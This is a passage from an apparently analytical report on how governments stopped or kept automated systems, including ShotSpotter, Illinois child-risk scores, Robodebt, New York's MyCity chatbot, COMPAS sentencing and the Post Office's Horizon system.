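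By the end of 2026 Chicago still had no contract. In November, 72 percent of voters in a nonbinding referendum supported bringing gunshot detection back, and the council voted 43–7 to demand a contract within 30 days. According to CBS News' *Lyft/Divvy scooter and bike contract extension, gun detection tech are top-of-mind*, by early December more than half the council wanted the old equipment back in the meantime. Johnson insists on a trial first. The city had planned to test one company's technology, but CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that every vendor on the shortlist will now take part, including SoundThinking. The trial could give Chicago its own figures, which it has lacked so far. According to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8*, council members learned in June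 that the city doesn't own the data ShotSpotter collected there.

New York kept ShotSpotter, even though the auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract until they had evaluated the system more thoroughly. The police answered that they couldn't do so in time, although almost six months remained, and that losing ShotSpotter might endanger the public. In February 2025 Comptroller Lander refused to register the renewal. His office could object only on procedural grounds, and it objected because the company had added an optional fourth year, according to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025). Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal, worth about $21.8 million, that runs to December 2027. Other cities have renewed too, including Albuquerque, which signed for five more years in the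 spring of 2026, according to SoundThinking (2026).

### Scoring children in Illinois

Illinois's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used a program called Rapid Safety Feedback to score children on their risk of death or serious injury, which are much rarer events than gunfire. The program is one of the twelve cancelled systems that Redden, Brand and colleagues studied in depth in *Automating Public Services* (2022).

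The program came from Eckerd, a nonprofit that ran child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida. After nine children died there, Eckerd reviewed those deaths and all 1,500 of the county's open cases, looking for recurring risk factors and lapses in casework. Lindert (2016), Eckerd's senior quality director, described this history in testimony to Congress. Route Fifty's *Saving children, one algorithm at a time* (2016) reported his statement that no child in Eckerd's care in the county had died of maltreatment in the three years after the program began. By then Illinois and several other states were adopting it.

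Three years without a death is weaker evidence for the software than it looks, because a county that acts after an unusually bad run of deaths will probably see fewer afterwards, whatever it does. Eckerd had also introduced closer case reviews and better safety planning, which might have protected the children just as well without any scores.

George Sheldon, who took over DCFS in 2015 after a series of child deaths, made the program central to the reforms he promised. He had already worked closely with the vendor, Eckerd, in Florida, according to a newspaper story quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). Eckerd and a commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the department's electronic files and gave each child reported to the abuse hotline a score from 1 to 100. The work cost $366,000, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program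 designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*.

The program rated 4,100 children as having a 90 percent or greater probability of death or injury within two years. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 3,690 of the children would have died or been injured in that time. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* puts deaths from maltreatment in Illinois at 2.16 per 100,000 children in 2016, or a little over 60 that year in a state with almost three million children. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so this rate alone doesn't refute the scores. But anyone at DCFS who took the scores literally would have expected thousands of deaths or injuries, and could have begun checking within months whether they were happening.

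Eckerd later said it regretted the wording. According to WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017), a score was only meant to show how closely a child matched past cases. Most of the children who died may have been very young and had earlier reports of violence at home, for instance, but the same is true of a great many children who survive. Because such deaths are rare, a child can closely resemble those who died and still be very unlikely to die.

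Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* pointed out that 4,100 extreme warnings amounted to less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases the nonprofit had analysed in two years. That is still about 170 warnings a month, and Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) says they overwhelmed caseworkers.

The department didn't act as if it believed the scores, either. According to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018*, some families the department passed to private agencies had a rating that gave the child a 99 percent chance of death or serious injury. The agencies' contracts did not allow them to refuse. The inspector general thought such a rating should have led someone to ask whether the child was safe at home, whatever its statistical worth.

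Meanwhile, the program failed to predict the deaths of children whom the department had already investigated several times, though these might seem the easiest cases to predict. Eckerd blamed the data and said that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in what it supplied. After ending the program, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, which suggests that the software could not always connect a new report with earlier ones about the same child. If so, Eckerd had a fair excuse for its model, but Illinois would still have been paying for warnings based on inadequate files, a problem that a presentation using Florida's records could not have revealed.

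Beverly Walker, who succeeded Sheldon as director, ended the contract in December 2017. The Associated Press (2017) quoted her as saying, "Predictive analytics (wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases." That alone was thin evidence, because even a tool that catches 80 percent of true cases misses one in five, and a director hears about the children who died but seldom about a child whom a warning saved. She was judging the software mainly by its failures, whereas a vendor's audience sees mainly its successes. But she also had thousands of extreme scores that the vendor itself no longer defended as probabilities, and the two problems together gave her good reason to stop.

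### Whether anyone is safer

Agencies can easily count alerts because they already keep most of the records. The counts show how much staff time a system takes up, but not whether it protects anyone. Police might find evidence after only one alert in ten and still reach a few wounded people in time to save them, or they might find a shell casing every time and never catch anybody.

To measure a system's effect, researchers compare places that have it with similar places that don't, before and after it arrives, as Oshkosh could have done with its cameras. SoundThinking credits ShotSpotter with a 26 percent reduction in fatal shootings in Detroit, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). But Chicago's homicides fell steeply in the year after the city switched ShotSpotter off. Without such a comparison, neither fact is much evidence of ShotSpotter's effect.

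Studies with a proper comparison have mostly found that police respond faster but crime does not fall. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* describes an evaluation in Kansas City and Chicago, which found that the system detected gunshots sooner and got officers to the scene sooner but did not make the public safer. Chicago's inspector general cites a study of 68 large counties from 1999 to 2016 that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

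A recent study in Detroit found that the system had no measurable effect even on average response times. The city's police chief says it led to 256 arrests in 2025. Both may be true, since officers might have made many of those arrests anyway after a 911 call.

These studies could still miss a benefit, because an ambulance that arrives sooner may save someone without preventing the shooting. A study that counts shootings or arrests would not detect this, though one that counts homicides might. Bill Conway, a member of Chicago's council, said in FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimates ShotSpotter saved 85 lives a year. Divya Ramjee, one of the Detroit researchers, said that better data on deaths, ambulance times and what happened to victims could have made her study more conclusive.

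A system can also do harm where nobody thinks to measure it. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied Chicago's response to other emergency calls as ShotSpotter spread through the city. Dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to these calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The delays were longer when few officers were on duty and when gunshot alerts were frequent, as one would expect if the alerts were tying officers up. The police also became about 9 percent less likely to make an arrest when answering an emergency call.

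If that is right, response times should have improved once Chicago turned the system off. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that responses also became about two minutes faster in the rest of the city, so ShotSpotter could account for at most 2.2 minutes of the improvement. It adds that the gap between the two areas didn't appear until December, three months after the shutdown, and attributes it to the season. The first objection is plainly correct, and the second makes the remaining 2.2 minutes doubtful, so Topper and Ferrazares's study is the better evidence of a delay.

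Officials deciding whether to keep a system also need to compare it with what they would do without it. In Illinois, that would have meant asking caseworkers to judge the same children without seeing the scores. Without ShotSpotter, police usually wait for someone to call 911.

Officials can easily make the wrong comparison when they judge whether a system helps. In 2024, when Chicago's council was trying to keep ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, the police produced figures on response times. Officers arrived more than two minutes sooner after a ShotSpotter alert alone than after an alert accompanied by a 911 call, according to WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024). But both groups had an alert, so the figures can't show how long officers would have taken without one.

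New York's auditors made a better comparison, between ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls about shots outdoors. In June 2023, officers reached the scene in an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes and 28 seconds after a call. The 98-second difference was well short of the five minutes suggested by the city's published data, which included robberies and other emergencies. The police replied that the true gain was larger because people hesitate before they call, and response times don't count that delay. That seems likely, though nobody knows how much larger it was.

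The auditors also found that nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings the police confirmed after an alert that month. These cases are the clearest gain from the system, but in some of them people may not have called because they assumed the microphones had already alerted the police. The inspector general in Chicago cites a St. Louis study that found about 30 percent fewer 911 calls about gunfire after ShotSpotter arrived, and the Detroit researchers also found a drop in reporting.

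That month, New York spent roughly $600,000 and at least 427 hours of officers' time. In return, it learned of up to 33 shootings that it might otherwise have missed and got a head start of perhaps two minutes on the others. The police already had most of the records needed to work this out, but the auditors found that they did not routinely do so.

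## Why do some warnings end a system's use while others are set aside?

New York's police renewed their ShotSpotter contract after auditors had advised them to evaluate the system before renewing, while in Illinois a new director of child services dropped Rapid Safety Feedback. The evidence against the Illinois program was stronger, which may fully explain the different outcomes. But the strength of the evidence doesn't explain every case. One Australian department had legal advice against an automated system before the system existed, and the government still ran it for about four years.

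### What stopped 61 systems

Redden and colleagues tried to list the automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched news stories and government documents, and found 61. Officials had stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, although some of the police forces concerned may already have tried it.

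The researchers then recorded what had contributed to each decision.

| Contributing factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
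| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Vendor's decision to withdraw the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The average system appears in between two and three rows. The top row suggests that officials often stop a system because they have noticed that it doesn't work, but the count doesn't show who raised the doubts, or whether officials would have acted on them without a newspaper story. Of the 31 systems that officials stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Almost every critical government review came with critical coverage, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

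The 19 cases counted under legal action include nine in which city councils had banned facial recognition or predictive policing. The researchers found only ten legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

An official can't use these counts to estimate how likely a critical story is to end a system's use. That would also require counting the systems that journalists criticised but governments kept, which nobody can do reliably while most governments publish no list of the systems they use.

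### Forty campaigns

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes some systems that survived. The researchers compared 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments, and 24 of the campaigns ended with someone abandoning the algorithm. They built a timeline of each campaign from news articles, court documents and other public sources, and sorted the events into six phases.

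A campaign starts with *discovery*, when people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it. In *diagnosis*, critics collect evidence. When Missouri planned to allocate home care by algorithm, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses worked out how it would affect 1,200 patients. In *dissemination*, critics try to get other people to notice. *Dialogue* follows if the algorithm's owner answers, and the first answer is often a denial. An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.

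In the *decision* phase, the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, unless a court or legislature decides first. The researchers call the last phase *death*, which covers winding the algorithm down and dealing with its past decisions. Most owners let those decisions stand. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut by algorithm, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. A campaign may skip phases or return to earlier ones.

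Campaigns succeeded sooner when the people harmed were using the product themselves, as with a chatbot, than when an agency was using it on people who had never heard of it. Press coverage helped. Oregon's human services department had piloted a child welfare algorithm for four years, and decided to drop it two weeks after a critical story. Campaigns also succeeded sooner if outsiders could test the algorithm and if the owner had announced it in advance. Owners found it harder to abandon an algorithm when other procedures depended on it, because they had to replace those procedures too.

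Court challenges took the longest. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement about a formula for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Most of the 24 endings were voluntary, but few owners publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts sometimes contributed in ways the public record doesn't show.

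These cases don't show that 60 percent of such campaigns succeed. The researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had left plenty of public documents, and they stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so ShotSpotter counts as abandoned because Chicago dropped it, even though New York renewed it.

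### Escalation of commitment

Neither study had much access to what officials were thinking when they carried on. Psychologists have studied such persistence as *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it.

In Barry Staw's classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive with research money to invest. Half of them chose which of two company divisions should get $10 million, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. When the figures were bad, students who had made the choice themselves gave the chosen division about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited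 the choice gave it about $9 million.

The second group rules out the explanation that people were sensibly putting more money into a weak division to rescue it, because both groups should then have done so equally. Staw thought the extra money came from people's need to justify their earlier decision. However, the participants were students investing imaginary money, and none of them had to answer to a minister.

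Later work suggests that something similar happens in real organisations. In 1997 Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks and found that they were more likely to write off bad loans after senior executives had left. Perhaps the newcomers found it easier to admit that the loans were bad. But banks with serious problems may also replace their executives more often, so this study is weaker evidence than the experiment.

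Mark Keil, who studies information systems, applied the idea to software. In 1995 he described a computer company that had spent about a decade on a program to help its sales staff put together orders, although most of them didn't want to use it. Software projects are especially prone to this because nobody can see how much work is left, and a project can seem nearly finished for years.

Keil and Ramiro Montealegre later studied how Denver freed itself from the automated baggage system that was delaying its new airport. They described four steps, in which an organisation recognises the problem, re-examines its original choice, looks for an alternative and then manages the exit. Denver's mayor brought in outside consultants, and in August 1994 the city decided to build a conventional baggage system as a backup. With that backup, the city could open the airport even if the automated system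 wasn't ready, and the airport opened the following February.

In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways to reduce escalation. People put less into a losing course of action if they had set a minimum target beforehand, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. An agency could copy either idea fairly cheaply, but both depend on the decision-makers seeing the bad results.

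### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia pays income support every fortnight and reduces it according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. But the tax office usually had only a total for the year, or for the period an employer had named. The department divided this total evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

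Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. (All amounts in this case are Australian dollars, and the rates are invented.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and claims the full benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income, so she owes nothing.

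Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, so the department calculates that it overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. That makes a debt of $5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,435.

She could avoid the debt by finding her old payslips, if she received the letter and understood it. But the letter might ask her to confirm that she had earned $26,000, which was true. If she confirmed it, the department would average the figure and send her the bill.

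Commissioner Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry into the scheme, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). According to her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department already compared its records with tax data before Robodebt. But it treated a mismatch as a reason for staff to look at the file and contact the recipient or employer, and staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was to process 866,857 mismatches from three years with as little human involvement as possible. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

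### How the legal warning disappeared

Officials in Australia's Department of Human Services, not a vendor, devised the income-averaging scheme. They identified no legal obstacle in their first minute on it, in June 2014, according to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine. That November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law required using people's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. A former director there told the inquiry that the advice was "black and white", the broadcaster SBS reported.

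*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes doubts in Human Services as well. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her colleague Jason Ryman agreed but felt he had no time.

The legal warning reached ministers in February 2015, when Human Services sent them a minute noting Social Services' advice that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

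By 3 March, the officials' draft proposal for Cabinet no longer contained the warning. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, along with dozens of others for the budget. Because the number of cases was the same as in February and the expected savings had barely changed, Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan was fundamentally different.

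Like the audience at a demonstration, the members of that committee saw what other people had chosen to show them. Unless they had read the earlier minute, they did not know about the warning and so could not have set it aside.

### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

In September 2016 the department went from trying the online system on about a thousand people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas newspapers were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents charities and community services, wrote to the minister for human services explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers defended the scheme, but in January 2017 the department paused the online system to make improvements.

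The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into Robodebt that month. Social Services then obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no law or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion but not the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the scheme by giving people a chance to correct the figures, but the proposal had included that chance from the start.

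The Ombudsman decided not to question in his April 2017 report whether the law allowed averaging. He criticised many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Human Services had contributed a good deal to the text. The online system resumed, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report whenever anyone challenged the scheme's legality. The review may have delayed further scrutiny, which independent reviews are supposed to make more likely, because it allowed the government to claim that somebody had already checked.

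Some of the department's own lawyers were unconvinced by the argument for averaging. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, who worked for Human Services, told the inquiry he had called the argument "weak" in advice to a colleague in 2017.

People appealed against their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not lawfully prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's count that, across the tribunal, members were not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. Holmes noted that the 114 decisions had not considered the legal provisions on which Carney relied.

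An agency that lost four-fifths of its cases on one point would normally have to respond, but Human Services had two ways to avoid doing so. It could follow the tribunal's order for the person who had appealed and keep averaging everyone else's income. It could also decline to appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read one of the key rulings.

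Carney lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Losing the position left Carney free to criticise the scheme publicly, and his 2018 article, together with another tribunal decision, led Social Services to consult outside solicitors. In August 2018 the solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it.

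### What ended the scheme

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which publishes its judgments. In March government lawyers advised the Department of Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence, hoping to end the case, and got zero.

But it also took the lawyers' suggestion and consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. He advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel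 debts of $1.751 billion.

The legal argument had hardly changed since 2014, but a court could now rule on it in public, and the government could no longer end individual cases by cancelling the debts of whoever sued. Courts don't always correct official mistakes so well. In Britain, they convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

The savings that the budget had counted on don't easily explain why the government persisted, because they were already falling short. There had been fewer debts than predicted, and the average debt was smaller. The department also had to hire large numbers of temporary staff because the online system worked so badly. By 2018, stopping would have saved the government money. But it would also have meant admitting that hundreds of thousands of people had received unlawful demands, and each new batch of letters made that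 harder to admit.

### Who knew

Holmes put her findings about six individuals in a sealed chapter and sent them to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In February 2025 Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, decided that the commission should investigate after all. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which followed in March of that year after private hearings with 39 witnesses, sets out many of the sealed findings.

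The commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because important admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

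It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. In the sealed chapter, which was harsher, Holmes had concluded that Morrison understood that the proposal relied on averaging, and that officials had warned him it was unlawful. The two inquiries addressed different questions, since an official can fail badly without being corrupt in the legal sense. In her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called on the government to publish the whole chapter.

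Escalation of commitment can explain why officials who had promised large savings didn't want to hear that their plan was unlawful, but it doesn't explain well what the Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman did. Staw's students all saw the bad figures, whereas in Robodebt some of the people who had the warning withheld it or explained it away. An organisation could follow all the advice on de-escalation and still fail to stop using a system if its decision-makers receive edited reports.

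### New York's chatbot

New York's leaders had heard about the MyCity chatbot's errors. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In spring 2024 two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and published the results. The chatbot had said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It had also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

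The administration had presented the chatbot confidently. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that the city must not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence it's encouraging illegal behavior* (2024). A partner at a firm that worked on the chatbot recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

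The city kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported in April 2024 in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Adams promised to fix the problems and have the best chatbot in the world.

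Fixing a system can be a good response to a warning. Staff corrected some of the chatbot's answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat its responses as legal advice. But business owners had used the chatbot to find out what the law required of them, so by adding the notice the city withdrew much of what it had offered.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and within weeks called the chatbot "functionally unusable". The city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the 2024 articles and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, the mayor's spokesperson told The Markup (*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2026). Mamdani acted on evidence that the previous mayor had had for almost two years.

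Money can't have been the whole reason. Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at about half a million dollars, roughly 0.004 percent of the city's $12 billion budget gap, and admitted that saving this amount would not close the gap. The chatbot was also a small part of MyCity, a project to put city services online. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the project had been poorly managed, had already cost $100 million and was due to receive another $81 million under its managers' plans. The chatbot was easier to explain at a press conference than the whole project, and it was easy to switch off because no other city service seems to have depended on it.

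### Changed minds or changed officials

In several of these cases, the person who stopped the system had not been responsible for adopting it, as Staw's experiment would predict. Mamdani had no part in MyCity, Illinois's new director had inherited the risk scores, and Chicago's mayor had campaigned against ShotSpotter before he took office. But newcomers can also gain from a predecessor's failures, so a new official who drops a system may have judged it no more carefully than the official who defended it. Mamdani brought up the MyCity chatbot while blaming the "Adams budget crisis", according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

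A change of officials does not always end a system's use either. The Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Robodebt inquiry points out that one prime minister introduced the scheme, a second expanded it and a third defended it. All three led the same coalition, so none could blame the other side. Human Services also had a new head by 2018, Renée Leon, who asked its chief lawyer whether averaging was lawful, but the scheme ran for another year. Holmes concluded that the lawyer had dishonestly overstated the legal case for averaging in her reply, although the anti-corruption commission later found no corrupt conduct by her.

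Oshkosh's council, which reversed its vote on Flock within a day, is the best example here of officials changing their minds. The reversal was about as easy as one can be, because the police chief could check the disputed fact on a screen and the council could blame the vendor. To reverse course, Australian ministers would have had to blame their own departments or themselves, and then repay hundreds of millions of dollars.

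By July 2026, according to City & State, Mamdani's administration had begun to embrace AI, though he avoids using it himself. If one of its systems starts giving residents wrong answers, he will have to decide what to do about a product his own staff chose.

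## How do courts reconsider technical evidence they have accepted?

Judges have less freedom to reconsider software they have relied on than a mayor, who can switch off a chatbot at any time, as Mamdani did. Judges mostly have to wait for someone to appeal, and the person with the best reason to appeal may already be in prison.

### Paul Zilly's six months

On 15 February 2013, Judge James Babler of Barron County, Wisconsin, sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. But Babler had seen Zilly's scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. It rated him a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for crime in general. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and gave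 Zilly two years in state prison and three of supervision, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica.

A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts", though he had gradually softened. He still disliked the idea of judges basing decisions on COMPAS alone. On 14 November 2013, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given 18 months originally if he hadn't had the score.

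By the judge's own account, COMPAS had added six months to Zilly's sentence. It doesn't explain all of the sentence's severity, since 18 months in prison is still much more than the year in jail that both sides had wanted. Babler was also guessing at what he would have done nine months earlier. But judges seldom quantify how much a piece of evidence influenced them, and Babler was correcting his own decision, which people are reluctant to do because of escalation of commitment.

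According to ProPublica, Brennan testified about what the scores were for and didn't say that Zilly's were wrong. He had sold his company, Northpointe, in 2011, but he still had reason to want his invention to look good, so the judge could easily believe him about its limits.

### Warnings on paper

In August 2013, between Zilly's two hearings, another Wisconsin judge, Scott Horne, used COMPAS in sentencing Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his high risk scores. *State v. Loomis*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, gives the sentence as six years in prison and five of supervision, but ProPublica gives it as eight and a half years in prison.

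Loomis argued that the use of the score had denied him due process, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he couldn't test it. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis*. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision.

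The court also required five written warnings in any presentence report (the background report a judge reads before sentencing) that includes a COMPAS score. The warnings state that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and can't identify particular high-risk individuals, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. They also state that studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers developed it for decisions after sentencing.

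The Department of Corrections had warned in Loomis's presentence report that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged Horne to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and Horne cited them. The Supreme Court chose written warnings as its remedy, even though the warning in Loomis's report had not prevented this use of the scores.

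The Harvard Law Review comment predicts that the longer list will do little better. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" doesn't learn how serious the questions are, so can't tell how far to discount the score. It also mentions anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have seen even when they know it is weak evidence. It favors courts excluding tools whose makers keep the method secret, or limiting their use until researchers have studied them further.

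Warnings with numbers might work better. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that only 20 percent of those whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and results from Florida may not hold in Wisconsin. But a judge in Zilly's case could have used the 20 percent figure. Wisconsin had no figures of its own because it still hadn't finished a validation study in 2016, after using the software statewide since 2012.

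The Loomis case also included live testimony, so it doesn't show that live questioning works and warnings don't. At a hearing after Loomis was sentenced, the expert David Thompson testified that COMPAS wasn't designed for decisions about imprisonment and that courts knew very little about how it compared one person with others. Horne replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

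Thompson was an expert for the defence, whereas Brennan had made the tool, which may be why one judge changed his decision and the other didn't. Horne also had other grounds for his decision besides the score, since he had largely accepted the prosecution's account of the shooting. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. At both hearings, though, the judge had to say what he would have done without the software, which a judge reading a printed warning doesn't have to do.

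The Wisconsin Supreme Court would have benefited from asking more about COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although the court "needed all the help it could get" in understanding the system.

### How Horizon's figures became evidence

A judge can decide how much weight to give a risk score, but in Britain's Horizon cases the evidence that any crime had happened came from the software.

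In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained, across its branches. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for shortfalls. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed it should, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster, usually bringing the case itself instead of leaving it to the police and public prosecutors.

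According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 were reportedly based on Horizon evidence, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. That is six or seven times as many a year. Someone at the Post Office might have asked why so many more sub-postmasters appeared to be stealing after the new computer system arrived. But Horizon could also have been catching thefts that paper accounts had missed, and managers who trusted the software may have seen the prosecutions as proof that it worked.

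Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, fought her case at trial in October 2010. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might have produced the £74,000 shortfall, and called their own expert. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system about as well as anyone. He discussed one known bug but maintained that Horizon was generally reliable. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would put others off the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

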